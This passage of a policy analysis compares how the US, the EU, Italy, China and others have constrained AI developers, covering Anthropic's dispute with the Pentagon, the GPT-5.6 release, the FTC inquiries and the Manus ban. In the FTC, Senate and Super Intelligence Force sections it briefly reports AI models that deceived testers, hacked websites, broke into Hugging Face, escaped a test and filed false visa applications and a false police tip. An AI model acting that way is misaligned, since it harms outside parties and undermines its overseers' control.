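Whether the Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions depends on which restrictions the government meant. Some were contract terms, and Anthropic had trained others into the model. An order could have targeted either kind, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, which quoted an expert who said both uses would be "without precedent".

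The government had a better case on the contract terms. It could argue that it wanted the same model on different conditions, which the Act lets the President set. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service and that it sold Claude to nobody without them. Commerce Department regulations normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but Commerce can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

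Anthropic's practice also weakened its argument. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that the company had already built Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the civilian one, and had allowed government customers uses that it denied to others. Restrictions that vary by customer look more like terms of sale than part of the product. Still, Anthropic had never dropped the last two restrictions for any customer.

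An order to retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker argues that if Congress had wanted to make companies produce things they do not ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. The government's best answer is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, though the FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the Act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression, which the courts have not settled.

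This threat and the threatened supply-chain designation are not strictly incompatible, though Amodei had called them contradictory. The Department could have valued Claude highly while distrusting Anthropic, and an order would have stopped the company from withdrawing. But if officials really expected Anthropic to sabotage Claude, forcing the company to retrain the model would have been reckless, because they would have been relying on a supplier with a new grievance. Both threats make more sense as ways to win the contract dispute. Baker notes that having a power available is sometimes enough leverage.

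A company that refuses an order under the Act faces criminal penalties. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days. Defying a threat carries no penalty under the Act, but the company has no order to challenge in court. Anthropic refused, and the Department responded by carrying out its other threat, the supply-chain designation. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act in favour of the designation.

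The threat to use the Defense Production Act also carried a political risk for the government. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, and two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using it against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for a strong Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that in October the administration was still directing money under the Act to energy projects. Congress may have renewed the Act by then, but the money could also predate the deadline.

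### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), ten days before Commerce sent its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order concerns models with advanced cyber abilities and gives instructions to federal agencies, not developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which of these models are "covered frontier models".

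Section 3(b) told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The order counts the 30-day review period back from a model's release to trusted partners, which usually comes before its public release. News reports, such as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, often described it as the 30 days before public release. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview with partners would wait about six weeks before selling the model to the public. Thirty days is a maximum, and a draft from May had allowed 90. Some industry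 officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore gain no such power from the order, but section 5(a) preserves the powers they already had, including Commerce's power over exports. Under section 5(c), companies cannot enforce the order in court, so Anthropic could not have used it to challenge the June licence requirement.

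A developer that stays out of the framework therefore breaks no rule and faces no penalty under the order, but after Kessler's warning it has reason to expect closer attention from BIS.

Agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August and planned to brief companies on it three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release it, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules for frontier AI. Developers the government did not brief also have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

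### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before the framework existed, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Neither office can license or ban a product. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request from a single unnamed source and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

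OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it launched the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, as a preview for about 20 companies. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It also said that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies taking part. Officials would have a veto over OpenAI's choice of companies if it needed their approval, but not if it was only informing them.

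OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had "permission" for the release and had been required to submit the models for approval. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the June order supports the claim of a legal requirement, since OpenAI described a request and the order specifically avoided creating a permit system. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

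OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by doing so. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for two weeks, and Commerce could have tried to impose the same licence requirement on OpenAI with another private letter. OpenAI's lawyers could have thought of the letter to Anthropic without officials mentioning it. But OpenAI has not said that this risk influenced it, and it may have wanted a cautious launch anyway.

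OpenAI lost much less by agreeing than Anthropic did because of the June letter, though the delays were of similar length. OpenAI postponed its public launch by 13 days and lost some early sales. Anthropic had to withdraw for 18 days a product that customers were already using, and did not know when it could restore it.

A company in OpenAI's position would also struggle to get a court to review the request. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress views they dislike. To use that rule, a developer would have to show that releasing a model is protected speech, that the government was targeting its views, and that the request was really a threat. OpenAI had publicly treated its cooperation as voluntary, which would have made the threat very hard to prove.

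### The FTC and Senate inquiries

By autumn the government had turned its attention to incidents in which AI models acted against outsiders during training or testing. Unreleased models had hacked websites, and some had behaved deceptively in tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, was investigating whether developers had harmed consumers.

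The FTC cannot hold back a model simply because the model is dangerous. It would have to show, for example, that a company had misled customers about safety or had caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid.

News of the inquiry came out on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A person familiar with the inquiry told Curi (2026, *Scoop*) that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC had asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The same person said the FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to compel leading executives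 to testify.

These demands have more legal force than the White House's request to OpenAI, but they can only compel a company to provide evidence. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company can argue there that the demand is too broad or outside the agency's authority. Refusal does not bring an automatic fine. To change how a developer trains or releases models, the FTC would need to win a case or negotiate a settlement. The demands are the inquiry's main known result so far.

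Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI in September after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A senator's questions are not binding, and a company that ignores them mainly risks bad publicity. A committee can issue a subpoena, and refusing to comply can lead to contempt proceedings. Neither a senator nor a committee can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. The inquiry could still matter if it leads to a new law.

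### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

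A company could therefore have declined to sign without breaking any law. But refusing would have stood out while the FTC was investigating the industry and the White House was considering binding rules. Signing also creates a legal risk, because a voluntary promise can become enforceable. If a developer tells customers that it has safeguards it lacks, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive.

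Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The force has 120 days to send Trump recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

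Within a week, the force tried to impose a duty on AI companies. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also submitted a false tip about a murder. In a statement on 9 October, the force's leaders told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. They added that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

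They named no law creating the duty and no penalty for ignoring it. Eight days later, Clayton used the visa applications to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests the statement had not already required it. The force's leaders had mentioned the memorandum of understanding with the developers as part of their response to such incidents, but a voluntary agreement cannot bind companies that did not sign it.

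The force has influence through the people who run it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a co-chair, so a developer that reports an incident to the force is also reporting to the head of an agency that is investigating the industry. Another co-chair, Emil Michael, led the Department's talks with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment against it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the force asked Michael to design the process for reporting incidents at its first formal meeting. Anthropic in particular has reason to worry about how officials will use what it tells them. The day after the meeting, three agencies published guidance, also voluntary, on preparing for and responding to incidents.

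On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and set deadlines. According to the White House's account, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

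### How the instruments compare

The table ranks the government's instruments by legal force, from strongest to weakest, and includes the designations and the licence requirement for comparison. Instruments with little legal force can still work quickly. The White House used an informal request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 about as quickly as Commerce restricted Fable 5, and there was no order for a court to review. That makes informal requests attractive to officials even when they have binding powers.

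| Instrument | Legal force on the developer | Speed | Notice | Scope for court review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export licence requirement by private letter | Very high: covers private customers, with criminal and civil penalties | Immediate | None required | Narrow: mainly whether officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution |
| Defense Production Act order (threatened only) | High: criminal penalties for refusal, but doubtful power to compel a new product | Potentially immediate | Three days' warning in Anthropic's case | Moderate: a court could suspend an order within days; none for the threat alone |
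| Section 4713 designation | High, but only for the agency's purchases and related subcontracts | Immediate in urgent cases | 30 days, or afterwards in urgent cases | Moderate: D.C. Circuit only, which deferred heavily to Hegseth |
| Section 3252 designation | High, but only for national security systems | Days | None required | Wide in Anthropic's case; narrower if the secretary keeps his reasons secret |
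| FTC investigative demand | Moderate: compels evidence, not changes to a model | Weeks for documents, often much longer for a case | Written demand | Wide: the FTC needs a court to enforce it |
| Congressional inquiry | Low for questions, moderate for a committee subpoena | Weeks to months | Written questions or subpoena | Limited: mostly in disputes over subpoenas |
| Framework under the June executive order | None | Up to 30 days before release to partners | The developer chooses to take part | Very limited: the order creates no enforceable rights |
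| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | Days | Informal | Very limited: the developer would have to prove coercion |
| White House accord | None, unless a broken promise misleads customers | Three to four months to the first deadlines | Negotiated with the signatories | Almost none: there is no order to challenge |

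## How other governments have acted against AI developers

The European Union has a law specifically about AI models, and China makes developers register them before the public can use them. The US designations and the June licence requirement rest on laws that Congress did not write with AI models in mind. Other national regulators have mostly relied on privacy and internet law. Italy used privacy law to take ChatGPT offline three years before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

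### The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under the Commission's guidance, they apply to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so Anthropic and OpenAI have the same duties as France's Mistral.

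Developers must document their models, tell businesses that build on them what the models can and cannot do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Their developers must also test for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights.

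These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, too late for that grace period.

The Commission's most drastic power is to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It would normally get there in stages:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents or information. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
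2. If the answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.
3. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
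4. The Commission requests a measure. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the developer refuses, the Commission can send it preliminary findings, consider its reply and impose a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $46 billion a year, the rate Anthropic reached in the second quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

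The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. A developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the Commission's file. The Commission can demand deep access to a model, including the weights and everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the Commission's testers did.

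The Commission could move faster than the five stages suggest. The AI Office does not have to hold a dialogue. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures against a systemic risk, but does not expressly require one before a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage in the Act's preamble that gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety. That law normally gives a company ten working days to respond before a decision, with an exception for urgent cases.

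Because the Commission "requests" a withdrawal and the penalty for refusing is a fine, a rich developer could in theory keep its model on sale while it fought the fine in court.

The implementing regulation closes most of that gap. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and it lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, the Commission must find that the developer appears to have broken the AI Act and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the AI Act protects.

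This power is the nearest European equivalent to Lutnick's letter of 12 June, and it may be open to challenge. The AI Act authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, but neither of the articles the Commission relied on mentions an interim ban. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power. The Commission could answer that it already had the power to seek a withdrawal, which would be of little use if a dangerous model stayed on sale for months before then.

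The Fable 5 jailbreak shows how the two systems differ. If the Commission had received Amazon's findings in late August 2026, it would have had to connect the jailbreak to a breach of the Act, such as a failure to reduce a known risk, before it could ban the model. Lutnick did not have to claim that Anthropic had broken any rule. A European ban would also have covered only the EU, and Anthropic could have complied by blocking users there. Estimating users' locations is far easier than checking their nationality.

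### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv in August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

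Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reported instead that the 30 or so companies, some of them Chinese, were answering questions about safety, but Mondaq's account is more specific.

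Mätzler notes that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". Article 91 nevertheless obliges a developer to answer, and the Commission can fine one that does not.

The requests followed incidents in which AI agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases and was building its own secure facilities to test them.

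In October Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the Commission had opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the step it describes is an information request about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August letters covered the same subjects, so Virkkunen may simply have named two of the recipients. Information requests are the only part of this procedure that the Commission is known to have used, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

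Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because some of the models were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading is generous, because the Act applies to companies that place a model on the market, meaning they make it available for the first time, and a company whose agent escapes from a test has not offered it to anyone. Commerce faced a similar problem in June, when it had to treat a customer's use of a hosted model as an export.

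### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Before the AI Act, EU countries could act against AI companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response.

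The Garante cited a bug that had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days earlier. It also said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of that data to train the model. Its other reasons were that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages.

OpenAI blocked Italian users because it could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing their data, which the order prohibited. The order did not ban ChatGPT itself, and Anthropic later withdrew two models that Lutnick had likewise not formally banned. On 11 April the Garante published a list of changes it wanted. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, gave people a way to object to that use and asked users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks.

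The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

The Garante's second case was against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot had become popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

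The Garante's order against DeepSeek had no end date, and the app was still blocked in Italy that summer. The Garante had much less leverage over DeepSeek than over OpenAI. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away and got its money from its owner, a Chinese hedge fund, so losing Italian users had little effect on its finances. It also publishes its models' weights, so anyone in Italy could still download them and run a copy.

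### Registration before release in China

China intervenes before a model reaches the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover text, images and other content generated for people in mainland China. Developers must ensure that this content upholds "core socialist values" and does not undermine the state. Developers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any public chatbot, must also complete a security assessment and register.

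The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China. The developer tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can also test the model before the national office decides. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of those.

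This is formally a registration, but it works as a permit because a developer cannot lawfully open such a service to the public without it. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

The rules do not apply to research, to tools a company uses internally or to services it offers only abroad. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

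### China's review of Meta's purchase of Manus

China also controls who can buy its AI companies. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus. *The Manus Decision* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign-investment security review to undo an AI deal. Manus is not a frontier developer, because it builds its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) on other companies' models. But its case shows more directly than any other here how a government can reverse an investment.

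The company's history affected the outcome. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 built the first version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a paper by a Chinese disputes lawyer. The founders added a Singapore company around 2023. In spring 2025 they raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital fund. Soon afterwards they moved the headquarters and most of their China-based staff to Singapore. By December, Manus had 105 employees and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

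Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. The companies never published the price, which press reports put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The deal closed that month and Meta had absorbed Manus's operations by the spring, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

On 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. On 27 April an office in the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to cancel it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the agency announced the decision in a single sentence that did not name Meta.

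#### How the security review works

The planning agency and the Commerce Ministry run the review together. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe compares the review with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. A foreign buyer must notify the office before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Control can mean a majority of the shares or enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

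The preliminary review takes up to 15 business days, the general review up to 30, and the special review up to 60, though officials can extend the special review. They can approve the deal, approve it with conditions, or prohibit it. If the deal has already gone through, they can order the buyer to dispose of what it bought and restore the earlier situation.

The decision contains no legal reasoning, so Chambers offers only a plausible reconstruction of how Chinese law could apply to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly", and the decision referred to the Manus "project", not to the Singapore company. Officials could therefore treat the technology and the team as a Chinese business that had changed its address.

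That approach is hard to evade, but it gives founders no clear point at which a company stops being Chinese. Manus was still treated as Chinese after it had moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff abroad and closed its services in China.

Meta and Manus also had no right to ask officials to reconsider the ban or to challenge it in court, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final. Chambers argues that the procedure is less abrupt than it looks, because a buyer can consult the office beforehand, answer its questions, change the deal or accept conditions. A ban probably means that such talks failed. The three and a half months between the ministry's statement and the ban left time for talks, but the decision does not record whether any took place.

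Chinese officials have defended the ban only in general terms. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reported a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that China reviews foreign investment according to law. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued in a commentary translated as *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that China was not stopping AI companies from going abroad.

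Both Zhou and Chambers think industrial policy mattered as well as security. On their account, officials did not want a company that had grown with Chinese engineers and data to strengthen an American competitor. This explains why the company's move to Singapore did not help, but it also makes "national security" a very broad ground for stopping a sale.

#### The separation and the new funding round

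Undoing the deal took about four months. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) also reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*).

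Because Meta's acquisition was being unwound, Manus told some customers in August to back up their data and restore it later, and some temporarily lost access. On 1 September the company said it was independent again under its founding team. Later that month it announced it was hiring staff to build products for China, a market it had exited, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

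Manus raised more than $500 million in October. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. Manus did not disclose its valuation, but earlier press reports put it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had reportedly offered.

The ban cancelled a $2 billion deal, but Manus could still raise capital. The ban seems to have changed the source of that capital, since an American fund led the 2025 round and investors focused on China led the later one. The higher valuation does not show that the ban was harmless, because investors were paying much more for AI companies generally by late 2026 and Manus had released new products. A sale to Meta would also have let the owners cash out, whereas a funding round leaves most of their wealth in the company.

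#### Limits on foreign money and on travel

The Manus decision may be part of a wider policy, though the evidence for that is weaker because it comes from one news organisation's reporting and not a published rule. Quartz (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies had told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American investment unless they had prior clearance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits. If the report is accurate, these limits affect access to capital more directly than anything American officials did to Anthropic, because they restrict a whole group of investors.

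The evidence about share listings is firmer. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), China's securities regulator has been tightening its approach to "red-chip" structures, in which a Chinese business raises money through a company registered abroad. Many Chinese technology companies have used these structures to reach foreign investors.

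Reports about the founders' movements are disputed. According to Chambers, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China. The newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal ban. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. By September the two co-founders were able to attend a product launch in Singapore.

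### South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia

South Korea dealt with DeepSeek more gently than Italy had. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found problems with how the app handled personal data and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed them. DeepSeek agreed to do so and admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law. New downloads stopped on 15 February 2025, but existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open.

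In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included what users typed, which went to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April after a ten-week suspension. This was the longest of the temporary interruptions described here but probably the least disruptive, because existing users kept their access.

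In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked it on 10 January. Malaysia's communications regulator did so the next day, after sending two notices to X and xAI. The regulator said the companies had relied mainly on users to report abuse.

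Both blocks were short. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February but said it would block Grok again if the problem returned. The harm was easy to see and the remedy fairly specific, so both sides could tell when the companies had done enough. Anthropic lacked that clarity in June because the US government had not published any standard for Fable 5 to meet.

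The blocks had no visible effect on xAI's funding. The company had announced a $20 billion round on 6 January, after the scandal over the images began but before either country acted.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Who decides | Ground | Notice and speed | Appeal | Who has been affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU restriction or withdrawal of a model | European Commission | Breach of the AI Act or systemic risk | Developer normally heard first; faster interim ban in urgent cases | EU courts | Nobody yet; the rules cover EU and foreign developers alike |
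| Italian data-protection order | The Garante | Unlawful use of personal data | Immediate for ChatGPT; two days after the first questions for DeepSeek | Italian courts | Foreign developers |
| Chinese registration | Cyberspace Administration of China | Political content and security | Before public release | None set out in the Interim Measures | Mostly Chinese developers |
| Chinese foreign-investment review | Office led by the planning agency and the Commerce Ministry | National security | Up to 105 business days, or longer if extended | None | An American buyer and a company with Chinese origins |
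| South Korean suspension | Privacy regulator recommends, developer agrees | Handling of personal data | Within weeks of the app's rise | No order to appeal | A foreign developer |
| Indonesian and Malaysian blocks | Communications ministry or regulator | Sexual images made without consent | Immediate in Indonesia; after two notices in Malaysia | Ordinary courts | A foreign developer |

The United States stands out for using security powers against one of its own leading developers. Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia acted against foreign companies. China regulates its own developers closely, but it stopped the Manus deal to keep a company from coming under foreign ownership. None of these governments excluded a domestic developer from public contracts as a security risk after a dispute over contract terms.

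The American action also affected customers in far more countries. In 2023 only Italians lost access to ChatGPT, while the French and the Germans kept it. In June 2026 a US government decision cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers in every country. Only a developer's home country can do this, so European officials could complain about the withdrawal but not reverse it. China's order to Meta also affected Manus users abroad, but they got the service back under new ownership.

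Other governments have gone further than the United States. China requires developers to get approval before they release an AI model, and no American law requires this. The European Commission can fine a developer a share of its worldwide sales and demand to see its models' weights, while the US government gets early access to new models only because developers agree to it.

China's power to cancel a purchase is less unusual. As Chambers points out, the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business years after ByteDance had bought the company TikTok grew from, and Congress later passed a law to force a sale. ByteDance eventually reduced its stake to just under 20%. But Congress published its reasons, and the Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge before ruling against it, whereas Meta received a one-sentence decision and could not appeal.

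On paper, the EU gives developers the most protection, with published duties, a hearing and a court that can review the size of a fine. The Commission has not yet tried to remove a model from the market, so nobody knows how much of that protection would apply in an emergency. If the Commission used its interim power, a developer could lose access to the European market before answering any formal findings, and would have to ask the EU courts to suspend the ban.

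## How government action can reach a developer's financing

China stopped Meta from owning Manus, but American officials never ordered investors not to fund Anthropic. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity came closest, since it could have barred any company that did business with the military from investing in Anthropic. Otherwise, the government could affect Anthropic's funding only indirectly, by lowering the revenue investors expected or making them less sure of it.

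Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In March, three of its executives gave sworn declarations for its lawsuit, and in October the company listed its risks in its S-1. Anthropic had to show serious harm to get an injunction, so its executives had reason to stress what could go wrong. A company selling shares lists even risks it thinks unlikely, because investors can sue if it leaves out an important one. The executives' sworn accounts of what had already happened are therefore better evidence than their forecasts.

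### Sales to the government

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected the Pentagon's blacklisting to cost the company more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He forecast more than $500 million in revenue from the whole public sector in 2026, and said that revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defence contractors also cut ties.

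Anthropic said in its S-1 that government agency contracts made up less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Russell, a fund manager at Alpha Funds, told Fortune (2026) in March that he expected the dispute to have no "real negative impact" because it was "really just one contract".

Ramasamy's best argument was that Anthropic's public-sector revenue was growing quickly. It had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic projected that it would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. Investors pay for future sales, so losing this business could cost Anthropic more than its current size suggests. But one month of rapid growth from a small base is weak evidence for a five-year projection, and Anthropic's sales to private customers were also growing very fast.

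### Contractors and other customers

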